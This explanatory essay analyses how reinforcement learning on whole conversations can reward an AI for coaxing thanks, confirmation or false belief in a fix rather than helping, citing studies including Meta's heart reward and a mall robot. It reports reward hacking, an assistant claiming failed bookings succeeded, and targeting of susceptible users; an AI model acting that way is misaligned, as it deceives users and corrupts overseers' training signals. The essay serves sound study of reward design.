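# How conversational AI can steer users into giving evidence that they were helped

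## How a conversation becomes a training reward

Companies that build conversational AI usually finish a language model's training with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, something scores them, and an update makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some recent methods score a whole conversation, including the user's words, which the model can influence. If the score depends on signs of satisfaction, the model can raise it by helping users, but also by getting them to say thank you, confirm that all is well, or believe that a problem has gone away. Steering means changing what the user says or believes about the help in a way that raises the score without improving the help. Researchers have documented only a few cases of steering in training, and much of the remaining argument rests on how the training works and on studies of human interviewers.

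In an invented support chat, a woman just back from abroad writes that her phone has had no mobile data since she landed. In one version, the assistant explains that the phone is probably still tied to a foreign network and names the menu where she can set network selection back to automatic. She does so, the data returns, and she types "Yes, that worked, thanks." In the other version, the assistant suggests a restart, sympathises, and ends by asking "All sorted now?" She is standing in a taxi queue and hasn't restarted the phone, but she types "Yes, thanks" and puts it away, still without data.

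The policy is the assistant under training, a rule that chooses each reply given the conversation so far. A rollout is a complete conversation that the policy generates in training and that is then scored. The grader is whatever produces the score. Both versions of the phone chat contain visible evidence of help, which is anything in the transcript that a grader can interpret as a benefit to the user. The yes from the taxi queue is weaker evidence, since a polite person might say yes whether or not the phone worked. But a grader that looks mainly at how the user signed off will score the two conversations about the same.

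### One training step

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained a model to give emotional support, following the usual order of events. Each training step begins with a persona, background, emotional tone and intention for a simulated user, played by a language model. The model being trained writes a reply, the simulated user answers, and they alternate for up to ten turns. The conversation then gets one final score.

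A score means little alone, so many methods compare several attempts at the same task. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, sample a group of complete conversations for each task while keeping the simulated user's weights fixed. The technique goes by the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. In the version that Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use as their baseline, each rollout gets an advantage:

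advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of the tokens (word-pieces) the policy wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others.

Suppose the phone problem produces four rollouts, and the grader awards 1 if the user's last message confirms a fix and 0 if it doesn't. In the first, the assistant fixes the phone and the user confirms it. In the second, the assistant doesn't help but asks "All sorted now?", and the user, in a taxi queue, says yes. In the third, the user follows the assistant's correct instructions and leaves without replying. In the fourth, the assistant gives bad advice and the user complains. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the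 unhelpful second conversation more likely and the helpful third one less likely.

The comparison also means that when every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Zhao and colleagues, whose baseline reward checks the final database or task state, found that 39% of groups for their smaller model and 31% for their larger one were all successes or all failures. A grader that scores users' reactions can still find differences inside such a group. If no attempt fixed the phone, the user may still have sounded more contented in some attempts than in others, and the policy would then learn only from that difference.

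### Why leaving out the user's turns is no safeguard

The policy conditions on the user's messages, but training does not teach it to write them. Phan and colleagues specify that user utterances are "excluded from the policy loss", the quantity that an update tries to reduce. Practitioners call this masking. Even with masking, the user's thanks can affect what the policy learns.

They can, and the algebra is short. Write a for each of the policy's replies, h for the history before it, and π for the policy's probabilities. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the policy's probabilities for its replies and the user's probabilities for the user's messages. Only the policy's factors depend on the weights under training. The gradient of the expected reward R, which is the direction in which to change those weights, is therefore

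∇E[R] = E[ R × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Masking means that the user's messages have no term of their own in that sum, but the grader still computes R from a conversation that includes them. Suppose restart advice alone draws a closing "yes" from the user in 30% of rollouts, and the same advice followed by "All sorted now?" draws one in 60%. Averaged over many groups, the question receives a positive advantage, whether or not the advice fixed the phone.

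The outcome-only baseline gives every policy token in a rollout the same advantage, regardless of which turn helped. Training therefore reinforces or discourages a useful question, a mistake and the later repair of that mistake together. It also reinforces a needless "All sorted now?" along with the real fix it was added to.

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a finer scheme called reward-to-go, which credits each turn with the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, a reward of 1 in the fourth turn gives the first turn about 0.73. The aim is to credit early moves that make later success possible, such as a good clarifying question, but an early assurance that makes the user more likely to say yes later gets the same credit.

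Zhao and colleagues go further and treat the user's next message as evidence about the stretch of work just before it. The message scores +1 if the simulated user confirms, closes the conversation or supplies requested information, 0 if the user is vague, and −1 if the user asks for clarification, raises a challenge or changes their mind. The method normalises these scores within the group and adds them, at half weight, to the advantage from the verified outcome. During training of the smaller model, the share of positive reactions rose from 70% to 83%, partly because the simulated user confirmed more often and was vague less often.

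Steering would produce that, but so would better service. Verified success across nine customer-service test domains averaged 40.6% with the added reaction credit and 34.7% without it. The labels came from a private tag that the simulated user emitted with each message, so polite wording alone would not have earned the +1. Zhao and colleagues kept the weight on reactions low because they saw a risk of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the job better. They say the cap reduces the risk but does not remove it.

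### What each grader has to go on

How far the user's words matter depends on the grader.

| Grader | Basis of the score | User's words after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A user's click | The user's own impression | No need of them: the grader is the user |
| Reward model fitted to clicks | Earlier turns, latest prompt, reply | Not in the input |
| Reward model fitted to preferences | Earlier turns and reply | Usually not in the input |
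| Language-model judge of a conversation | The transcript | In the input |
| Simulated user's own rating | The simulated user's state after each reply | Generated alongside the rating |
| Follow-up likelihood | Probability of stock remarks | None; the remarks are hypothetical |

The user is the only grader in the table who can look at the phone, but she may click before she looks. People also don't rate by a fixed standard. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues had online workers train a virtual dog to cross a grid by rating every step from −50 to +50. In the last of three runs, everyone saw the dog take the same middling route. Workers who had previously watched it behave badly gave the first step of that route +9.8 on average. Those who had watched it take the middling route all along gave −18.3, and those who had watched it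 do well gave −10.8. People were rating the step against what they had come to expect of the dog. If users of chat assistants do the same, the same reply could get a thumbs-up from people used to a poor assistant and nothing from people used to a good one.

Clicks are also rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart reaction. The researchers therefore used past reactions to train a reward model that predicts how likely a new reply is to get a heart. Its input is up to ten earlier turns, the latest prompt and the reply. Because the input leaves out the user's next message, thanks that follow a reply cannot raise that reply's score, but wording similar to that of replies that received hearts in the past can.

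Other reward models learn from comparisons. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used one trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between counselling replies in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. The model scores each reply, and training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two of them, passed through a logistic function, gives the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other. Again, the score depends on the reply and what came before it.

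A language-model judge that scores a transcript usually sees the user's "Yes, thanks". How much that reply affects the reward depends on the judge's instructions and the reward's other components. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) combines a judge's score for qualities such as engagement with a comparison between the finished work and a reference solution, then subtracts a penalty for length. The comparison score is much harder to raise by charming the user than the judge's score.

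When a simulated user rates its own conversation, the same system acts as both user and grader. In RLVER, the simulated user updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply and uses the new score to write its next message. The reward for the dialogue is the final score divided by 100. The policy has to raise this score, so drawing out a polite thank-you would not be enough, but it is unclear how closely the simulated emotion resembles a real person's. PersuadeGym, one of the eight training environments in UserRL, defines success as a change in the simulated user's attitude. That is reasonable for a persuasion exercise, but a support assistant trained on the same kind of reward could earn it by changing a customer's mind about a phone problem without fixing it.

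Training can even reward approval that nobody has expressed. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) describes a grader that takes the probability a language model assigns to approving remarks after a reply, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and subtracts the probability it assigns to disapproving ones, such as "That makes no sense!". The score is an average of log probabilities over a hand-written list of remarks. A reply phrased to invite praise would presumably score well.

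### One reply or the whole conversation

In single-reply training, the conversation history is fixed. The policy writes several candidate replies to the same prompt, the grader scores them, and the episode ends. Han and colleagues sampled four candidates at a time and trained on the selected one. The user never reacts during training, so the policy cannot learn how a question affects the user's next message. It can only learn which wording the grader scores highly. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling work, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% when the reward model was the only source of reward.

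There are good reasons to reward a model for how the whole conversation turns out. Wu and colleagues point out that a clarifying question gets no reward when the grader looks only at the immediate reply, so models trained that way tend to answer at once, even when the request is vague. They instead simulate several continuations from each reply and average the scores of the resulting conversations. A writing assistant can then be rewarded for asking whether the conclusion should keep the tone of the introduction. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, user satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the model trained this way, and people spent 10.4% less time.

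The same arrangement rewards any reply that improves the user's later messages, even if it improves nothing else. Asking "All sorted now?" adds almost nothing to the score when the grader never sees an answer, but it can raise the score when the user's answer is graded too. Longer conversations don't solve the older problem of reward hacking either. Baldo and colleagues also trained their counselling model over several turns with a simulated user, and report that this did not prevent it.

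### Three routes to a better-looking transcript

A policy can draw out thanks by being warm and sympathetic and by saying goodbye at the right moment. Users naturally respond graciously, which makes the conversation look successful. None of this has to be false, and some of it is good manners. It becomes steering when the friendliness raises the score without helping to fix the phone.

Asking users for confirmation puts a more specific claim into the transcript than thanks does. A user who says thanks might be grateful for the effort, but one who answers yes to "All sorted now?" appears to be reporting that the fault is gone. Answering yes takes one word, and saying no would mean more typing.

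Presenting the problem as solved influences what the user believes. If the assistant had told the woman in the taxi queue that it had reset her line and that her data would return within minutes, she might also have thanked it sincerely and clicked the thumbs-up. This can mislead even an honest, attentive human grader if she cannot check the claim before giving her rating.

None of the three requires the model to intend anything. Its replies vary at random, some happen to score better, and the update makes those more common. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a safety-trained model that behaved almost entirely acceptably and repeatedly trained it on simulated users' positive and negative ratings. Their method searched for better-scoring behaviour only by random sampling. Within a few rounds, the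 model was telling users that bookings had gone through when the booking tool had returned an error. Williams and colleagues also gave trained models a hidden scratchpad to reason in. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate strategy, but its most noticeable feature was a bias towards justifying whatever the training had rewarded.

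## Why solicited thanks are weak evidence of help

A grader that rewards thanks relies on a statistical link: people whose problem has gone away say thank you more often than people who still have it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, measures how much that link is worth. It starts with the odds that the assistant helped, before anyone reads the user's last message. It then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the message is if the assistant helped than if it didn't:

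odds of help after the message = odds before × P(message | help) ÷ P(message | no help)

If users are equally likely to give thanks whether or not they were helped, their thanks are not evidence of help. Pressing users for thanks moves them closer to that point, so a grader that doesn't account for the pressing will score the conversation too highly.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a support assistant fixes the problem for 60% of its users, so the odds that it helped a given user are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Without being asked, 30% of the users it helped say thank you, and so do 5% of the others, out of politeness. Thanks are therefore six times as likely from a user who was helped, so they raise the odds from 1.5 to 9, a probability of 0.90.

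Silence is also evidence, because 70% of the users the assistant helped stay silent, compared with 95% of the others. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.74, which lowers the probability of help to 0.525. A silent user is still slightly more likely than not to have a working phone, because most people don't say thanks even when they were helped.

Now the policy starts ending every conversation by saying how glad it is to have been useful and asking whether the user is happy with its help. Its advice hasn't changed, and it still fixes the problem for 60% of users. But 90% of the users it helped now thank it, as do 60% of those it didn't. The likelihood ratio of thanks has fallen from 6 to 1.5, so a thank-you raises the probability that the user was helped from 0.60 to only 0.69. Silence has become more informative, since only 10% of the users it helped withhold thanks, against 40% of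 the rest, and it now lowers the probability of help to 0.27.

Two graders could each score conversations by the probability that the user was helped. The naive grader keeps using figures from before the AI began pressing users for thanks, while the calibrated grader uses current ones.

| Last message | Share of conversations | Calibrated score | Naive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks, no pressing | 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
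| Silence, no pressing | 80% | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Thanks after pressing | 78% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Silence after pressing | 22% | 0.27 | 0.525 |

Once the pressing starts, the naive grader's average is 0.78 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.525, or about 0.82. The calibrated grader's average stays at 0.60, the true rate of help.

The naive grader also does little to reward better help. If the assistant fixed every user's problem and never asked for thanks, 30% of users would thank it and its average score would be 0.64. If it helped nobody and pressed every user for thanks, 60% would thank it and its average score would be 0.75. Most real graders look at more than the sign-off, so the gap would usually be smaller. But where satisfied users seldom say thanks, asking for thanks can add much more gratitude to the transcripts than better help can.

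A language-model judge will make much the same mistake as the naive grader if it gives transcripts that end in solicited thanks the same higher marks it would give for unprompted thanks, even though it doesn't keep a table of probabilities.

### Why gathering evidence cannot raise the average

The calibrated grader would average 0.60 whatever the rates of thanks. Write H for help and E for thanks:

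P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The last expression is the grader's probability of help averaged over everything it might read, and P(H) is the probability it started with. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives this derivation and concludes that nobody can plan to gather evidence in a way that should, on average, raise their confidence in a fixed proposition. Statisticians call this rule the law of total expectation or, as LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* page notes, the law of iterated expectations.

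The same holds when the unknown is a rate rather than a yes or no. In an example from *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025), an analyst is about to watch two trials with an unknown chance of success. The analyst starts with a beta(2,2) distribution, which has a mean of one half and gives two, one and no successes probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. After those results, the analyst's mean estimate would be two thirds, one half and one third, respectively. Weighted by their probabilities, the three estimates average one half, the same as the starting mean.

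In the support example, the rises and falls in the probability of help balance out both with and without pressing for thanks, but their sizes differ. Without pressing, the 20% of conversations with thanks raise the probability by 0.30, and the other 80% lower it by 0.075. With pressing, 78% of conversations include thanks and raise it by about 0.09, while the other 22% lower it by about 0.33. The naive grader still applies the 0.30 rise when thanks are common, so its rises outweigh its falls.

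The rule applies to a fixed proposition. A calibrated average should rise if the assistant gives better advice and more phones work as a result, but not just because the policy elicits more thanks.

### How training finds the gap

Suppose the policy produces four rollouts with the same correct advice, and the phone works in all of them, but only one user says thanks. The naive grader gives that conversation 0.90 and the other three 0.525 each, so the group mean is about 0.62. Subtracting the mean gives an advantage of about +0.28 for the rollout with thanks and −0.09 for each of the others, although all four users got the same help.

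The effect of one user's good mood averages out over many groups, but a closing line that draws thanks keeps its advantage. Under the old figures, conversations in which the assistant presses for thanks average 0.82 and the others 0.60, so pressing will tend to score higher in groups that contain both.

Methods that also divide by the group's standard deviation turn the same advantages into +1.73 and −0.58. If one rollout differs from the other three only in receiving thanks, a bonus of 0.01 gives practically the same +1.73 as a bonus of 0.375. Reducing the bonus therefore does little when rollouts are otherwise equal. It does more when they also differ on, say, a verified outcome, because those larger differences then dominate the comparison. A weight applied after the division, like the half weight that Zhao and colleagues put on user reactions, does limit the effect of thanks.

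### Tampering and rigging

AI safety researchers described this kind of problem before anyone trained chat assistants on whole conversations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses it with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for reward and circles for other facts about the world. Arrows show what can affect what. Influencing a fact can help an agent get reward only if the fact lies on a path of arrows from a decision to the reward.

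A diagram of the phone chat would have at least two such paths. In one, the reply fixes the phone, the user says thanks because it works, and the thanks raise the score. In another, the reply makes the user more willing to say thanks whether or not the phone works. The diagram alone can't show that the policy will use the second path, because an arrow marks only a possible effect. As Everitt and colleagues point out, such diagrams can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't prove that one exists.

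Their name for the problem depends on what the agent influences. In feedback tampering, the agent influences the feedback that trains or updates the reward function. For example, a policy coaxes clicks out of users, and a company then fits a new reward model to those clicks. Coaxing thanks into a transcript that a fixed judge will score is closer to what they call RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function), in which the agent leaves the reward function alone but changes how its input relates to the task. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving.

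Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it takes the relationship between task and input outside the range the designer intended. Designers know that some users are more polite than others, and they probably also know that a friendly assistant gets more thanks than a curt one. So a warm goodbye might be within the range and a plea for approval outside it, but designers seldom write down where the limit is.

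A second line of theory concerns whether an agent can bias what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Banking carries a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable because the agent's behaviour changes the result it should expect. In an unriggable process, the expected result is the same whatever the agent does.

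By analogy, the naive grader is riggable and the calibrated grader is not, since pressing raises the naive grader's average from 0.60 to 0.82 with no change in the help. The analogy isn't exact, because the child is learning which goal to pursue, while the support assistant's goal is fixed and the grader is estimating whether the assistant met it. Help also depends on what the assistant does, so it makes sense to compare policies that help equally often.

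Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still learned to walk over and ask her before collecting the money, because only a recorded answer counted. This scored 9.5, while going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither and take the money. This scored 4.9 by the agent's own measure but −0.1 by the correct one.

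Both habits have plausible equivalents in a support chat. An assistant might ask "All sorted now?" when the phone plainly works, or avoid asking when the answer is likely to be no. The grid shows what the incentive favors in a very simple world, but not how often a language model will follow it. Armstrong and colleagues also mention a case closer to a leading question, in which an algorithm earns reward when a user enters a secret password correctly, so it has a reason to give the password away while nominally asking for it.

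An unriggable process can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded if its colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. White and black each still have an even chance of being the rewarded colour, so the average is unchanged, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. They therefore prefer a stronger condition, called uninfluenceable, in which the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't control.

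### When the grader knows and the pressing continues

Economists have studied people and firms that interfere with what others learn from results. In Holmstrom (1999), *Managerial Incentive Problems*, an employee's performance gradually reveals their ability. No contract ties pay to results, but each period's wage depends on how able the employee appears, so the employee has a reason to influence what others conclude. (Heinsalu (2018), *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors without qualitatively changing the results.) The term "signal jamming" comes from work on competition. In Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, a new firm uses its current profit to judge whether it has a future in the market, and an established rival preys on it to interfere with that judgement. In Rasmusen (1997), a monopolist can manipulate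 the profits that a potential rival observes.

For the same reason, training can keep a policy pressing for thanks even when the grader's scores are right on average. Suppose the scores account for how often the policy presses, but the grader can't detect which conversations it pressed in. This could happen if the grader reads only the user's messages, or if the pressure comes from a tone that builds over many turns. When the policy presses in half its conversations, the correct score is 0.73 for thanks and 0.47 for silence, which gives the correct overall average of 0.60. But pressed conversations score 0.68 on average and the others 0.52. Each update treats the grader's current scores as fixed, so training will make pressing more common.

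Once the policy presses every time, the correct scores are 0.69 with thanks and 0.27 without. The average is again 0.60, so the policy has gained nothing overall. But if it stopped pressing in one conversation, its expected score there would be only 0.36, because the grader would treat an ordinary user's silence as a refusal to give thanks under pressure. The grader's scores are still accurate on average, but users have to put up with the question.

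### Can the grader discount solicited thanks?

A grader could correct for this by giving less credit for thanks that the policy asked for. This works if the grader can see the request, has accurate figures for how such requests affect thanks, and uses the probability that the user was helped as the score. Pressing the user for thanks then earns 0.60, the same as not pressing, so the policy has no incentive to do it.

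It is hard to find out how often users thank an assistant that hasn't helped them, because transcripts alone don't show this. Everitt and colleagues describe the same difficulty for agents that use Bayes' rule to learn the designer's intended goal from user feedback. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from its own data how feedback relates to that reward, and the designer has to supply the relationship. Feedback the agent has already influenced breaks the natural assumption that users give feedback roughly in line with their aims.

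A phone company could check its records to see whether a user's data connection was working again. If it had those records for every conversation, it could reward the policy for restored connections and ignore the thanks. Checking a random sample would take less work and would catch large errors. But a sample of 100 conversations would include only about 40 users the assistant hadn't helped, so the estimate that 60% of such users say thanks would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

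The figures also go out of date. Suppose the company updates the grader to 0.69 and 0.27, and the policy then finds a more insistent closing line that draws thanks from 98% of the users it helped and 90% of the others. The probability that a user who gives thanks was helped is now 0.62, but the grader still awards 0.69, and its average score is 0.67 against a true rate of 0.60. The update was worth making, because that average is much closer to the true rate than the earlier 0.82, but it leaves a new gap that training can exploit. A neutral question, such as whether the data is working, would need its own figures. A discount for requested thanks also wouldn't affect spontaneous thanks from a user whom the policy had misled into believing that the phone was fixed, a tactic known as deceptive inflation.

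Experiments by Williams and colleagues give some evidence that filtering out one harmful behaviour can lead a model to learn another. When they used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, their booking assistant stopped learning to lie about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. They also found that when only 2% of simulated users were inclined to reward harmful replies, the trained model learned to recognise those users from the conversation and target them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

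A discount based on averages would not work against that kind of targeting. Some people will thank anyone who asks, whatever happened to their phone. Their thanks have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of help stays at 0.60. A grader using the average figure for pressed users would still award 0.69, so a policy that pressed only these people would receive 0.09 too much each time they thanked it. Nobody knows how easily a policy could identify these people among real users.

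Armstrong and colleagues suggest avoiding the need for figures by basing the reward on what would have happened under some fixed, ordinary behaviour. To apply this to thanks, the grader would estimate what the user would have said if the assistant had given its advice and stopped. The policy's actual closing line would then add nothing to the reward. But the estimate depends on a model of users' reactions, and if that model predicts badly, the rewards will be bad too.

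Even perfect figures don't help a grader that turns its probability into a pass or a fail. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Three defendants in ten are guilty, so after a complete investigation she would convict 30%. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. It flags 60% of all defendants, and half of those flagged are guilty. The judge convicts everyone the investigation flags, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed it and her beliefs are correct on average.

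A calibrated grader with a pass mark of 0.65 has the same weakness. Without pressing, only the 20% of conversations that end in thanks pass. Pressing lowers the score for thanks to 0.69, which is still enough, so 78% of conversations pass. A pass mark of 0.50 reverses the incentive. Every conversation passes if the policy doesn't press, because even silence scores 0.525, while pressing would fail the 22% of conversations in which the user stays silent.

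## Training on users' thanks, reactions and farewells

Han and colleagues added a reward for heart reactions to the training of Meta's chatbot and tested the results on real users. Heart reactions and goodbyes both became more common. Follow-up questions at the end of a reply, where a chatbot might ask whether it had helped, fell by about half.

### Meta's heart reward

Users leave a heart by pressing and holding one of the chatbot's messages and picking the emoji. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that correlated with longer-term satisfaction, so they checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose percentage of hearts on the first day was ten points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. For thumbs-up, the same difference went with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-down, 7% lower odds. These figures compare different users, and people who enjoy the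 chatbot probably both give hearts and come back, so wording that draws an extra heart may not bring anyone back.

Han and colleagues trained the reward model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts from about 0.1% to 10% so that the model had enough positive cases to learn from. Given one new reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts given by users. But the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for tone and style.

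They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score, learned from expert annotators' preferences, and 0.3 on a safety score. In the live test, Meta randomly assigned each user to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
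| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.7% to 19% for the 9.7% increase and about 19% to 37% for the 28% increase. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, although one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. This matters more for the 9.7% increase, whose interval already comes close to zero.

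Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These are changes in a reward model's score on a fixed set of prompts; users in the live test didn't judge helpfulness. The percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Differences between scores are more informative because, as with the counselling reward model, they can be converted into the probability that an annotator would prefer one reply to another. An annotator would choose the baseline's reply over the aggressive version's roughly 56% of the time, and over the moderate version's roughly 52%. The loss on any one reply is small, but it applies across the whole service.

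The heart model had predicted increases of about 18% and 33% on its own fixed prompts, and both predictions fall inside the confidence intervals for the live results. Real users did leave more hearts, so the training didn't just produce wording that the reward model scored too highly, though it is less clear why users left them.

### Where the goodbyes came from

The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their average length hardly changed. Both heart-trained versions also tended to end conversations. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and the higher-scoring reply says hello, adds that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes went further, and when one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye every time.

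Han and colleagues trace this to the training data. Users generally left hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average message. This could happen even if users weren't reacting to the goodbye itself. For example, a user gets a good recipe, types "great, goodnight", reads "Bye, enjoy your dinner!" and taps the heart. The user liked the recipe, and both the goodbye and the heart came because the conversation was ending. A reward model trained on many such exchanges will score responses higher for containing a goodbye, and a policy trained on that reward model can then say goodbye to people who aren't leaving.

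Since the training scored single replies, everything the policy learned about farewells came from the habits of past users.

Users who leave hearts at the end of a conversation also have less reason to leave one on a reply that ends with a question, because the question invites another message. Han and colleagues print two replies to a user who is having a bad day. The baseline's reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher heart score leaves out that question, says that tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources. Some users would prefer the list, but the reply offers it before the user has said what is wrong.

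### What the live test can't separate

The 28% could come from warmer replies that people liked, or from farewells that prompted a click. The live test measured the two together.

By a rough calculation, most of the increase in hearts must come from something other than the word "bye". The aggressive version used it in about 2.1 more messages per hundred than the baseline did. If each of those messages drew hearts at twice the average rate, the overall rate would rise by only about 2%. Warmth is a good candidate for the rest, since hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warm tone is much of what people come for. But farewells could still explain more than this calculation allows, because a count of "bye" misses closings such as "Have a wonderful day!"

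Meta's figures are hearts per prompt, so they can also rise if conversations get shorter. Suppose one conversation in a hundred ends with a heart and the average conversation has ten prompts, which gives a rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot starts ending conversations after eight prompts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%, even though users leave no more hearts per conversation. The headline results don't show whether conversations became shorter, but a chatbot that asks half as many follow-up questions and says goodbye more often might well shorten them.

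Counting hearts per conversation would settle that point. Meta could isolate the effect of the farewells by removing the closing line from a random half of the replies and comparing how many hearts each half receives. Han and colleagues mostly limited the problem by giving hearts a lower weight in training, and they suggest that future training could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

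### A shopping-mall robot with three rewards

Han and colleagues changed the weight on one signal, whereas Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, changed the signal itself and kept the learning method the same. For twelve days they ran a 28 cm tall humanoid robot beside the floor maps in a Japanese shopping mall, where it gave directions and chatted with visitors. A language model wrote the robot's speech. The learning system controlled only how fast the robot spoke (slow, normal or fast) and whether the language model was told to give concise or detailed answers, which makes six settings.

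The robot learned separately from three yes-or-no rewards, with 480 interactions for each:

- **Rating:** the visitor gave 6 or 7 out of 7 on a tablet afterwards.
- **Closing:** the conversation reached a farewell, thanks or both.
- **Two turns:** the robot and the visitor each spoke at least twice.

Three of the researchers watched a video feed and decided the closing and two-turn rewards by majority vote. They set the success threshold for ratings at 6 because visitors had rated the robot generously in earlier studies, and a threshold of 5 would have counted nearly everything as a success.

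The robot chose its settings by Thompson sampling. It first tried each setting about five times. Then, before each conversation, it randomly drew a plausible success rate for each setting, based on the results so far, and used the setting with the highest draw. This method chooses successful settings more and more often but occasionally retries those with a poor record.

The table shows how many times the robot used each setting, with the success rate in brackets. Because some data were missing, the two-turn reward covers 467 interactions.

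| Setting | Rating | Closing | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 44 (41%) | 96 (33%) | 198 (60%) |
| Slow, detailed | 39 (49%) | 9 (0%) | 8 (25%) |
| Normal, concise | 98 (63%) | 148 (39%) | 99 (56%) |
| Normal, detailed | 240 (61%) | 105 (36%) | 18 (50%) |
| Fast, concise | 16 (38%) | 114 (39%) | 27 (44%) |
| Fast, detailed | 43 (56%) | 8 (0%) | 117 (60%) |

With ratings as the reward, the robot spoke at normal speed and in detail half the time. With closings as the reward, it gave concise answers in three quarters of its conversations. With two turns as the reward, it favored slow, concise speech and, less often, fast, detailed speech. Song and colleagues suggest that detailed answers make a tidy ending harder to reach because they prolong the conversation or open new topics. As evidence, they cite the two detailed settings that never produced a closing.

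Those zeros come from nine and eight conversations. A setting with a true closing rate of 36%, the average across the whole closing run, would get no closings in its first five trials about one time in nine, and Thompson sampling rarely selects a setting again after such a start. Detailed speech at normal speed also ended in a closing about as often as concise speech did. In another 450 interactions, for which Song and colleagues used all six settings about equally, slow detailed speech ended in a closing 29% of the time and fast detailed speech 47%.

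Song and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair because most of those extra interactions took place on holidays, with a different mix of visitors. The comparison still suggests that the zeros were more likely bad luck than an effect of detailed speech. Overall, the robot reached a closing in 36% of conversations when it was learning to do so and in 37% when it used the settings evenly. The robot moved toward different settings under different rewards, but each reward was tested in only one run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

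The robot received the closing reward for a farewell, whether or not the visitor found the shop. A policy that wrote its own words might have learned to ask "Was that helpful?" or to say goodbye early. This robot could change only how fast and how fully it spoke, so it could not learn to ask for thanks. Its results are evidence about the choice of reward but don't show how readily a system will steer people.

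### Rewarding the mood of the user's reply

Researchers used people's reactions as a reward before the current generation of chatbots. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, had about 45,000 recorded exchanges between people and a range of older bots. Users could vote replies up or down but seldom did, so Jaques and colleagues instead scored the feelings users showed in what they typed. One reward measured how positive the user's next message was, using a model trained to predict emojis from tweets. Another counted signs of laughter, such as "ha" and "lol".

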